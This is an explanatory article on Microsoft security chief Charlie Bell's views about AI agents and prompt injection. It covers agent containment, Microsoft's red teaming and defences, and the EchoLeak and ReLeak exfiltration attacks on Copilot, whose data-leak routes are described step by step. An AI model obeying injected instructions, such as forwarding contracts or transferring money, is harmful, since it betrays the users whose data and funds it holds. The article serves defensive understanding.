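# Charlie Bell on Securing AI Systems

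## Who is Charlie Bell, and why does he think AI systems are hard to secure?

Charlie Bell is a software engineer and executive who led Microsoft's security organisation from August 2021 to February 2026. During that time, Microsoft built large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into products including its office software and security tools. Bell argued in talks, interviews and an essay that these models give attackers a way in that older software did not, because anyone who can get a model to read their text may be able to influence what it does.

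Bell began as a programmer on the space shuttle, writing software for fitting payloads into the cargo bay, and turned to databases after the Challenger accident, as he recounted in CyberWire's *Microsoft EVP Charlie Bell on the Future of Security* (2023). He worked at the database company Oracle for seven years and then at a start-up, which Amazon bought in 1998 along with its twelve people. He stayed at Amazon for 23 years. He helped build Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, and was one of its top executives for 15 years, according to GeekWire. Microsoft confirmed his appointment in September 2021, but he would start work only after a settlement with Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Former Amazon Cloud Executive Joins Microsoft to Lead Security* (2021). McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that his new organisation had 10,000 employees. It made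 the security products that Microsoft sells, and Bell told investors in Microsoft's *Deutsche Bank Technology Conference* (2023) that he was also responsible for protecting Microsoft itself. But according to an early GeekWire profile of the organisation, groups inside the product teams remained responsible for the core security of each product, and an AI assistant usually ships as part of a product.

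### An assistant that reads email

A language model on its own only produces text, such as a summary of the morning's messages in someone's mailbox. If it has tools and access rights that let it search old mail, open attachments and send replies, it becomes an AI agent, which can also take actions.

Now suppose a stranger sends the user an email that tells the assistant to find the latest contract in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of new emails, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails, including the stranger's, into a single prompt. If the assistant then forwards the contract, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, which means feeding a language model text that it treats as instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in an email, file or web page that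 the model reads for its user, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. Forwarding the contract is an example of data exfiltration, which means getting private data out of a system to someone who should not have it. Microsoft (2025) lists data exfiltration and unintended actions with the user's credentials as possible results of indirect injection.

The stranger had no right to open the mailbox, but tricked an assistant that did. Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its legitimate access on another's behalf. This is hard to guard against because the request to forward the contract comes from the user's own assistant, with valid credentials, so it passes a permissions check.

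### Data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and commands apart. If someone types "delete all messages" into the search box of a properly written mail program, the program searches for those words.

Engineers had to learn to keep commands separate from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign fixed this by giving the commands their own channel. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, exploits the same kind of fault and has a comparable fix. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the user's input, and the database engine never treats the contents of that slot as a command.

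A language model has no such slot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. The developer's instructions and the stranger's email are both part of that same sequence of tokens.

The same is true inside the model, which converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that all later computation uses. In a standard model, the word "send" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in the stranger's email, as *ASIDE* (2025) points out. Developers try to mark the difference by putting delimiters around the email or adding a warning that what follows is only data. But those marks are also text in the prompt, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*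 (2026) rates them as useful engineering practice that doesn't create a hard boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved a stronger result: perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models of this design. The proof combines three results, and the email assistant illustrates each of them:

- Because all tokens share one kind of representation, the model cannot reliably recover which of them came from the stranger.
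- Attention, the mechanism by which tokens affect one another's processing, lets the stranger's tokens into the same computation that settles what the assistant does next.
- Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can phrase "forward the contract" in endlessly many ways, so training cannot certify that the model will handle all of them alike.

The theorem rules out eliminating successful attacks only for architectures that lack an enforced separation between control and data, which is how developers build models now. Layered defences can still make those attacks rarer, according to the paper. *ASIDE* tries a different design. It applies a geometric rotation to the embeddings of data, so that "send" in an email no longer has the same numbers as "send" in a request. Models with this change separated instructions from data better in tests, even without special safety training,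 and developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the original training. This is progress, but it gives weaker protection than the fixed slot gives a database, because the model receives a clearer signal about where text came from but nothing forces its output to reflect that signal.

### Bell's warnings in 2023

Bell described the basic mechanism in a CyberWire interview released on 8 August 2023, well before most of this literature appeared. He explained that people converse with generative AI in natural language, whereas older programs accept a fixed set of requests through a programming interface. He said that anyone who gets into that stream of language can manipulate the AI, and he saw a new order of trouble once attackers could do this to AI agents. "I think we'll use AI to defend AI," he said, and he praised systems that detect attempted manipulation.

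Bell gave the warning in a few sentences of a conversation that was mostly about how AI could help defenders. He expected AI to work across the 65 trillion security signals Microsoft processed each day, and to relieve a shortage he put at 3.5 million unfilled security jobs. He did not discuss how well an AI detector would resist attack. A detector that is itself a language model reads the same hostile email as the assistant and is vulnerable to the same kind of trick. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

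Three weeks later, on 30 August, Bell spoke to investors at the Deutsche Bank conference about Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts that a few customers were then trying out. It combined GPT-4, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI, with models specially trained for jobs such as querying data. Bell said that people can change a large language model's answers through its prompts, and so "you've got to make sure these models cannot be manipulated". He also wanted a guarantee that one customer's data could never reach another. This is a separate problem, because a badly partitioned system can leak data without a hostile prompt.

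Bell said Microsoft did a lot of red teaming, which means attacking its own AI systems to find their failures before others do. Its testers worked on the base model, the added models and the combination of them all. Testing the combination is easy to neglect, but the email assistant shows why it matters. Typing hostile text into the base model shows whether it will write something it should not. The base model has no mailbox, so testers have to send a hostile email to the finished assistant to learn whether it will leak a contract.

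Bell was stating a requirement to the investors. He did not say Microsoft had met it, and he called the work a long journey. Still, the requirement makes sense only if somebody can meet it.

For a while, Microsoft's public focus remained on manipulation of its AI. By March 2024 it was designing "prompt shields" against people who trick its chatbots, according to *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024). When Bell addressed investors again that December, in Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024), he talked mostly about how attackers and defenders could use AI, and little about attacks on the AI itself. Microsoft's sales leader had made a fake video in which Bell praised the sales leader's work and then asked him to click on a link, which Bell found disturbing. Bell expected attackers to use language models to write tailored phishing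 emails and, as the models' reasoning improved, to move through a company's network automatically.

### Double agents

AI agents are the main subject of *Beware of double agents*, an essay Bell published on Microsoft's blog in November 2025, which gives his fullest explanation of why they are hard to secure. An attacker who manipulates an agent with broad privileges can use whatever access it has, which Bell calls the confused deputy problem. Agents can be manipulated this way because they operate in natural language, where instructions and data are "tightly intertwined", so a malicious new instruction is hard to tell from a familiar safe operation. He adds that the risk grows with "shadow agents", which nobody approved or which no longer have an owner. He compares them to the phones and laptops that employees began bringing to work, which security teams could not protect because they had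 no list of them.

The problems Bell describes make each other worse. Suppose an employee builds a mail-sorting agent, gives it full access to a shared mailbox because that is quicker than working out what it needs, and then leaves the company. The agent keeps reading email from strangers, with full access and nobody watching it. Only the mixing of instructions and data is specific to language models, though. Excessive privileges and poor inventories are old problems in computer security, and a company can work on both even while the flaw in the model remains.

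Bell cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. A footnote to his essay discloses that Microsoft sponsored the research. The essay also recommends Entra Agent ID, a Microsoft product that assigns identities to agents, so the company had something to gain from a large number. ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026) reports that 80% of Fortune 500 companies already use agents, a figure that also comes from Microsoft's research. The argument depends little on either number, since one over-privileged agent is enough to lose a contract. The numbers are mainly relevant to how hard it will be to keep track of agents.

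Bell took the diagnosis further in an interview about the essay for the podcast Talking AI, in the episode *Beware of Double Agents* (2026). A podcast directory dates the episode to 3 February 2026, the day before Nadella announced Bell's successor in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026). The interview must have taken place between the essay's publication and the episode's release. HatchWorks, the podcast's publisher, offers a machine-made transcript with gaps, so Bell's exact wording is not always certain.

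He explained there that a double agent works for an attacker while still working for its owner. Language models are always trying to please, he said, so an agent will also try to please an attacker who "hires" it. A thief who knows how can ask an agent to issue cheques to his personal account, which he could not ask of a company's SAP business software. Bell gave the example of a chief financial officer who builds an agent to file incoming email. Someone then sends an email telling the agent to ignore that task and transfer money. If the officer has the authority to make transfers and nothing restricts the agent, it may send the money.

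Bell also extended the idea of the confused deputy. Suppose an agent has three abilities, A, B and C. Its builders have considered A with B, and B with C, but never A with C, and an attacker can get the model to combine those two. In the mailbox example, reading confidential contracts and writing to outsiders are both ordinary office tasks, but an attacker can steal the contracts by getting the agent to do one after the other. A human employee would need some persuading to do something so odd, whereas in Bell's account an agent is open to manipulation across everything it can do. Bell also described a "zero click" attack, which requires no mistake by the agent's owner. An agent that sorts files comes across one containing hostile instructions and follows them while its user is busy with something else.

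Bell then said that every language model so far had turned out to be breakable, which is the remark hardest to reconcile with what he had told investors in 2023. He dismissed the hope of teaching a model never to respond to such manipulation and concluded, "You have to contain it," because models are non-deterministic. The same input can produce different outputs, so a model that refuses a hostile instruction in testing may follow it later.

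His understanding of the mechanism had barely changed since the CyberWire interview, but his view of where the protection has to come from had shifted. In 2023 he wanted models that nobody could manipulate, but by early 2026 he was planning for models to be manipulated. The essay's position is between these two, since it recommends both training agents to resist corruption and strictly limiting what they can reach. Bell still wanted models trained to defend themselves, and still expected AI to do much of the defending. He did not say what had changed his mind, although he mentioned that zero-click attacks had by then become public.

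Two months before the episode came out, David C had gone further, saying that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Bell did not propose holding agents back for that reason, and he thought the forecast of 1.3 billion agents might be too low.

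## How does Bell propose to keep AI agents under their owners' control?

Bell wants companies to treat an AI agent much as they would treat an employee who might be bribed. The company gives the agent an identity, makes someone responsible for it, limits its access to what the job needs and monitors what it does. In his essay for Microsoft, Bell calls this "Agentic Zero Trust". Zero Trust is an older approach to security that verifies every request, gives each person or program only the access its task requires (least privilege), and assumes a break-in has already happened. Most of Bell's scheme applies those rules to agents.

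### The steps

Bell proposes giving every agent its own identity and a named owner who answers for it. If an agent runs under its builder's login, its actions can't be distinguished from the builder's in the logs. Bell told HatchWorks that a company should assign an identity even to an agent it knows nothing about, much as Microsoft's analysts give an unknown group of attackers an identifier and then fill in what they learn. Having a named owner matters later, when the company has agents that nobody remembers building and someone has to decide which to switch off.

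The company also records what the agent is for and what its job covers. Bell regards this record as part of the agent's identity, because without it nobody can tell whether the agent has strayed from its purpose. The company then limits the agent's access to what that purpose requires. An agent that sorts email needs permission to read messages and move them between folders, but not to send messages or pay bills.

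The next step is to monitor the agent's actions, inputs and outputs. Security teams have long logged what applications do, but Bell said that with agents they also have to watch prompts for attempts at manipulation. The strictest rule in the essay is that an agent doesn't run if the company can't monitor it. Bell describes this as Microsoft's own practice but doesn't explain how Microsoft enforces it. The rule conflicts slightly with his advice to give unknown agents an identity, though a company can do both if the identity only labels the agent for investigators and doesn't give it permission to operate.

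To improve workplace culture, Bell wants managers to talk openly about AI risks, involve legal and personnel staff as well as engineers, and train everyone in the basics. He also wants employees to have approved places to experiment, so that they don't build agents without the company's knowledge.

### Containment and alignment

Bell groups these measures under two terms, containment and alignment, which he took from conversations with Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who became head of Microsoft AI. Bell uses containment to mean limiting and monitoring everything an agent can do, whatever the model decides. Nearly all the steps above are containment. Alignment means keeping the agent to its intended purpose and making it resist manipulation, through the model's training, standing instructions to refuse diversions, and a choice of tools that steers it towards the right course. Bell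 compared alignment to giving an employee security training.

Suleyman used both words more broadly. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he described containment as the ability to slow down or stop any technology at any point in its development. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asked how people could contain and align systems smarter than themselves, and described aligning an AI as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. That is close to what researchers usually mean by alignment, which is giving an AI the right goals.

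Bell's definition of alignment covers only whether an agent sticks to the job its owner gave it. A swindler's agent that sends fake invoices is well aligned by this definition if nobody can talk it into doing anything else. Researchers also worry about an AI that pursues harmful goals of its own without an attacker, whereas Bell's double agents go wrong because somebody manipulates them. His containment would help in both cases, because the model can't take an action it lacks permission for, regardless of why it tried. Suleyman put containment ahead of full alignment in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development*.

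### The finance chief's email agent

Bell told HatchWorks that the finance chief's email-filing agent should run inside a "bubble" and be unable to do anything outside it. He didn't go through how each control would handle the order to transfer money, but doing so shows how much the controls differ.

| Control | Effect on the transfer order | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and owner | The log shows that the agent gave the order, and staff know whose agent it is | The money may already have gone |
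| Recorded purpose | "File incoming email" puts a payment plainly out of bounds | A written purpose blocks nothing until another control enforces it |
| Least privilege | The agent has no right to make payments, so the transfer fails even if the model obeys | Misuse of the rights it does have, such as filing the bank's fraud warning where the officer won't look |
| Monitoring | Staff or software can spot the hostile message and the attempted payment | Attacks that resemble ordinary filing, and alerts that come too late |
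| Ban on unmonitored agents | The officer can't run a home-made agent out of the company's sight | Agents that the company hasn't found |
| Alignment | The model will usually ignore an order that has nothing to do with filing | Some wordings will still work on some occasions |

Least privilege provides most of the protection here, because the agent never needed to make payments. Suppose the officer now wants it to pay suppliers' invoices as well. The agent then needs the right to pay, and an attacker can send an email requesting a payment that the agent has permission to make. The company can still cap the amount, restrict payments to approved suppliers or require a second person to sign off. These are all forms of containment, but someone who understands the business has to think of them.

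### Abilities that are safe one at a time

Bell warns that abilities A and C are safe until an attacker combines them, which makes that job harder. Ten tools make 45 pairs to check, and twenty make 190. Some faults involve three tools, and ten tools make 120 sets of three. In Bell's account, part of alignment is helping the model understand that it should never combine A with C, but someone has to identify that pair as dangerous first.

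*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker way to check for one kind of harm, data theft. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published it about five months before Bell's essay. He warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A builder can ask which of these properties each of the ten tools brings, then check whether the agent as a whole has all three. This takes 30 answers and finds dangerous sets of any size, including single tools that have all three properties. Willison's example of such a tool is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code and publish changes.

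It is easy to overlook the ways an agent can send data out. An agent that loads an image from a web address can put stolen text into the address, where whoever runs the website can read it. In May 2026, after Bell had left the security job, Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described a case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could do something seemingly harmless, emailing its own user without approval, but the emails could contain images from outside websites. Opening one could send an attacker the links for downloading the user's files. Emailing the user and displaying an image are a good example of Bell's A and C.

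However, Willison's three properties don't cover the finance chief's problem, because the thief needs no private data, only an agent that reads strangers' email and can make payments. Bell's warning is broad enough to include this, but he gives no method for finding such combinations. Besides checking for Willison's three properties, a builder could ask which tools do things that are hard to undo.

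Splitting the work between two agents may not help either. In *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents*, Igor Sakhnov, Microsoft's deputy security chief for identity, warns that agents that call one another create new routes for attack. If an agent that reads email can call an agent that makes payments, the two together have the dangerous pair of abilities, even though neither agent has both.

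### Why train a model that can still fail?

In the essay, Bell tells companies to use only agents trained to resist corruption, which seems to conflict with his later remark that every model so far could be broken. The two are consistent if alignment makes failures rarer and containment limits the damage from each failure.

In a hypothetical example, a company needs a cap on transfers as well as its agent's training and filters. Attackers send the agent 1,000 hostile emails, and the training and filters stop 99% of them, so about 10 get through. If each success lets the attackers transfer $50,000, the loss is $500,000. A cap of $500 per transfer reduces the loss to $5,000. With the cap but without the training and filters, all 1,000 attempts succeed and the loss is $500,000 again.

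The sum is this simple because the thefts are small and add up. A confidential contract is different, since an attacker has to steal it only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. Each new attempt may take only another email. This is why Willison called stopping 95% of attacks "a failing grade", and he later said the same of 99%. For secrets of this kind, training mostly gives the owner more time to detect the attempts through monitoring, and the main protection has to come from limiting what the agent can reach or send.

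Models have improved since Bell's interview. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its coding agent in a test it commissioned. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested that a malicious software package could still get through. If such results hold up, they weaken Bell's remark that every model breaks, but his case for containment mostly stands because a company can't test every message an attacker might write.

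### Assuming the agent will turn

These proposals rest on a rule that security engineers call "assume breach", which means planning as if an attacker were already inside. Bell explained it to investors in December 2024, in a talk published by Microsoft, by comparing security to a football match in which the defender owns the field and can make it 20 miles long and the goal two feet wide. In practice, this means mapping the connections between a company's accounts and systems, then removing those the business doesn't need. For agents, it means working out what an attacker could reach through one that has already been turned against its owner.

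On the podcast, Bell put the same idea in terms of probability. An attacker has some chance of reaching one point and some chance of getting from there to the next, so the chance of reaching the most valuable target becomes small. As another illustration, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of passing each of four barriers would pass all four once in 10,000 tries on average.

That calculation assumes that the attacker must beat each barrier separately. An agent with access to the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system is already past several of them. If the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of manipulating it, the chance of reaching all three systems is also one in ten. Bell knew that attackers would look for such agents, as they now look for employees with administrator accounts. But his multiplication works only where the company has already kept each agent's privileges narrow,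 because any agent with broad access restores connections that the defender was trying to cut.

### The cost of tight limits

The main objection to containment is that it makes agents much less useful. An email assistant can't do much of its job if it can't read messages from strangers or can't reply to anyone. Willison wrote that he gets enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, although the risks worry him deeply. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT has the same problem. The setting limits outgoing network requests so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, said that it removes some functionality and "is not meant for everyone".

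Giving an agent more freedom but having it ask a person before doing anything risky is an unreliable compromise, because people often approve dangerous requests. In a study that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. An officer who approves forty genuine payments a day may well approve one that isn't genuine, so a fixed cap or a list of approved suppliers is safer than relying on the officer's approval.

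Bell's reply draws on his years at Amazon. He told HatchWorks that fear of breaches greatly slowed the growth of cloud computing, as customers discovered vulnerabilities they hadn't understood. He concluded that companies should build security in from the start, because a breach can stop adoption. This is a fair point about the danger of having too few limits, but he gave no figures, and it doesn't help a company decide which limits are worth what they take away. Bell also said that cloud customers could move slowly because they could stay in their own data centres, whereas AI is more powerful and is changing faster. By that reasoning, companies may keep deploying loosely contained agents even after they read about breaches.

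### From scheme to product

Microsoft sells products for most of these steps, so Bell's advice also described a market for his employer. Entra Agent ID, introduced in May 2025 while he led security, gives agents identities in Entra, Microsoft's system for signing in and controlling access. According to Sakhnov, each identity starts with no permissions, gains access when a task requires it and loses that access afterwards. Administrators can label agents and write rules for them, such as Microsoft's example of letting only agents approved by the personnel department reach that department's resources. When the person responsible for an agent changes jobs or leaves, the system can transfer responsibility automatically, according to Microsoft's documentation, which addresses the problem of orphaned agents in Bell's essay. The product became generally available in April 2026, two months after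 Bell's successor took over, according to devicebase's *General Availability* (2026).

By then, researchers had found a serious fault in the product, which was meant to enforce least privilege but gave its own administrators too much access. Microsoft had created an administrator role that was supposed to manage only agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with that role could also take over the identities that ordinary programs use to sign in. They could make themselves the owner of such an identity, add a new password or certificate, and sign in with it. In the worst case, this could lead to control of a customer's whole system. Silverfort reported the fault on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it by 9 April, according to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026).

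Agent 365 is the console a company uses to see and manage its agents. Microsoft introduced it at its Ignite conference in November 2025, according to Microsoft (2026), and released it on 1 May 2026. It costs $15 per user per month by itself, and Foley (2026), of the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, reported that it also comes in a $99 bundle with the company's office software and AI assistant. At release, Microsoft (2026) listed agents that take part in team workflows as still in preview, meaning customers could try the feature before its full release. The product also enforced Bell's ban on unmonitored agents in a small way. Customers in an early-access programme could block the common ways of running one personal assistant, OpenClaw, on Windows computers, and Microsoft planned to extend this to other agents.

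Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The company was also giving Entra identities to agents built on other firms' platforms, including those of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected to finish in December. Identity and inventory, the first of Bell's steps, have therefore progressed furthest. Microsoft was still previewing a continuously updated view of each agent's risk, and an extension to agents of the tool that grants privileged access only for as long as a task lasts. When it announced that extension, Microsoft (2026) warned that agents "inherit unnecessary privileges". The count of 50 million does not show how many of those agents have more access than they need. Largely, customers still have to work that out themselves or hire consultants among Microsoft's partners who sell it as a service.

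## How did Microsoft test and defend its AI assistants, and did the defences hold?

Microsoft's testers were breaking its AI products, and its engineers were building defences against prompt injection, well before Bell published his scheme for containing agents. Those defences make attacks harder, but in both 2025 and 2026 outside researchers still found ways to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into the company's office software.

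### The AI Red Team

Microsoft officially established its AI Red Team in 2018, three years before Bell took over security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works. Bell told investors in 2023 that Microsoft did a lot of red teaming, but it is unclear whether this team reported to him. He is not among the paper's 26 authors or the people they thank, and the paper doesn't place the team in his organisation. The team's record is therefore not evidence of what Bell achieved.

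Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. It starts with the harm a product could cause and works backwards to how someone might cause it. For each attack, the testers record the system, the person they are imitating, the methods, the weakness that lets the attack work and the resulting harm. In one example, a scammer hides instructions in a message to trick an email assistant into giving the user a malicious link. The testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

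Researchers often attack AI models by using a model's internal workings to calculate the input most likely to make it fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often work just as well. A model that usually refused to help with illegal activity when asked in text often complied when the testers wrote the request on an image.

The team did some of its most damaging work on complete products. In one operation, the testers discovered a product's internal functions by prompting it in a language for which models have little training data. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Some faults have little to do with AI. For example, a video-processing product contained an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems through a malicious file. The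 developers fixed this by updating the component and cutting off its network access.

PyRIT, a free tool that the team develops, automates the repetitive part of the testing. It can disguise a prompt in different encodings, carry on a long conversation that leads a model towards a forbidden answer, and use another model to score the replies. The testers also use it to repeat an attack and estimate how often it works, because a model's answers vary. People still choose the targets and judge answers in fields such as medicine. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who launched the team, told CSO Online in *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that his testers' existing tool "broke" when GPT-4 arrived.

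In April 2025, the team also published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. In one case, an attacker's message plants hostile instructions in an email assistant's memory, and the assistant acts on them when it handles later emails.

The team only looks for faults, and the product teams have to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues count operations and products but not the faults found or fixed, so their paper is better evidence of how Microsoft tests than of how secure its products became.

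### Layers of defence

In July 2025, Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, published an article on Microsoft's defences against indirect prompt injection. The article distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

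The first layer is the developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, which tell the model not to obey text from outside. Microsoft strengthens this with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text by putting randomly chosen markers around an email, inserting a special character between all its words, or converting the whole email into a code that the model can read but that looks nothing like the user's request. The last two methods help with long emails because they mark every part of the text. Spotlighting is still a probabilistic defence, because it works only if the model takes the marks into account.

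Prompt Shields, the next layer, checks text for injections before the model responds. Microsoft trained it on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it, but it may miss new ones. When it flags text, the application using it must block the prompt or take some other action. Microsoft acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to detect these injections with certainty. To gather more examples, it ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to beat a set of defences, and released over 370,000 of their prompts.

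Since some injections will get through, the remaining measures try to make them harmless:

- **Access controls.** A customer can label confidential files and stop Copilot from summarising them. This is deterministic, but it protects only the files that somebody has labelled.
- **Blocked exits.** Microsoft blocks known ways of sending data out. After the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an assistant could leak data through the web address of an image, the company closed that route and looked for variants.
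- **User consent.** Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. That stops an injection from sending the email by itself, though a careless user may still approve it.

Blocking an exit is deterministic only in the sense that it guarantees data can't leave by that route. An attacker could still get data out by a route that Microsoft hasn't thought of.

### FIDES

Microsoft researchers designed FIDES to give a broader guarantee. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it tracks where each piece of data came from and uses that to decide what an agent may do. Each piece gets two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

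1. The assistant fetches the emails. FIDES marks their text as untrusted and stores it under a name, such as "emails 1". The model that plans the work sees only the name.
2. The planning model asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails 1". FIDES stores the summary under another name and marks it as untrusted too.
3. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to the colleague. It hasn't read a word the strangers wrote, so they can't have influenced its choice of action or recipient.
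4. Ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy and then sends the message.

The second model comes from an earlier proposal by Willison. A hostile email can still make it write a false or empty summary, but the model can't send anything.

Some of the planning model's tasks depend on what an email says, such as creating a calendar entry if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an attacker's instructions. If the planning model processes the email itself, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted, and the policy can block actions such as bank transfers.

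Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired each of 97 user tasks with the attacks for its setting, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show how many tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

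| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the basic agent. FIDES lets the agent do more of its work under those checks. Averaged over the four settings, the agent with FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent under the same checks. The unprotected agent completed 84%, so even with FIDES, the checks lowered the completion rate by 34 percentage points.

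FIDES completes more tasks with a stronger model. It completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a weaker model, because o1 was better at working with data it couldn't see. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Other failures are intentional, though. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a policy against acting on untrusted text has to block them however capable the model is.

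The zero in the table also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every kind of field used in AgentDojo's attacks as untrusted, so no attack could arrive in text labelled as trusted. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. FIDES also treats the user's own messages as trusted, which mattered for two of the 2026 flaws in Copilot.

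### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and made it public in June, by which time Microsoft had fixed it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) said his team had found several ways to exploit it. An attacker only had to send someone an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material available to the assistant when it answered a request.

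In a comment on Ravia's post, Willison called the attack an extended version of one he had already seen on a dozen products, in which private data leaves through a web address belonging to the attacker. It worked only because Copilot followed instructions from a stranger's email and the software around it let the data out.

TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported the company's statement that no attacker had reached customers' data. EchoLeak was therefore demonstrated but is not known to have been used to steal data. It happened while Bell led security and became public five months before he warned about double agents.

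### The leaks of 2026

Researchers disclosed more Copilot flaws in 2026, after Hayete Gallot had replaced Bell. ReLeak, which became public on 3 December, was the most serious test of Microsoft's prompt injection defences because it needed no click and got past them in three different ways. Its top severity score was 8.6 out of 10. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another flaw at 9.8, but that one was a missing check on who was making a request, an old kind of mistake that can be exploited without prompt injection.

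The same researchers found it, now working for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented the three attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant retrieved the email along with other material and followed its instructions. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data then got out:

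- Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's own Bing service passed it on when it fetched the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and the data left when Microsoft's systems processed the file.
- Copilot ran program code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, and the code sent the data out anyway.

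Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, at most about seven weeks after it was reported. It fixed the other two flaws on 11 and 15 November, roughly 12 to 16 weeks after they were reported. Customers didn't have to install anything. Cato said it knew of no attack on a customer, although an outside company can't see everything that happens on Microsoft's servers.

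Microsoft's detector and other injection protections blocked none of the three attacks, though Microsoft had said a year earlier that it didn't rely on blocking every injection. The failures to stop data from leaving are more worrying, because those measures were supposed to hold after an injection had succeeded. Microsoft had already closed one image route and looked for variants, but attackers could still use an image by going through Bing. The sandbox was designed to give a guarantee, but the software didn't enforce it. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from that conclusion, but three working attacks are good evidence for it.

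FIDES might have stopped the third attack. Copilot called the code tool after reading a stranger's email, so a policy could have blocked the call. But someone would have had to write that policy and recognise that displaying an image can send data out.

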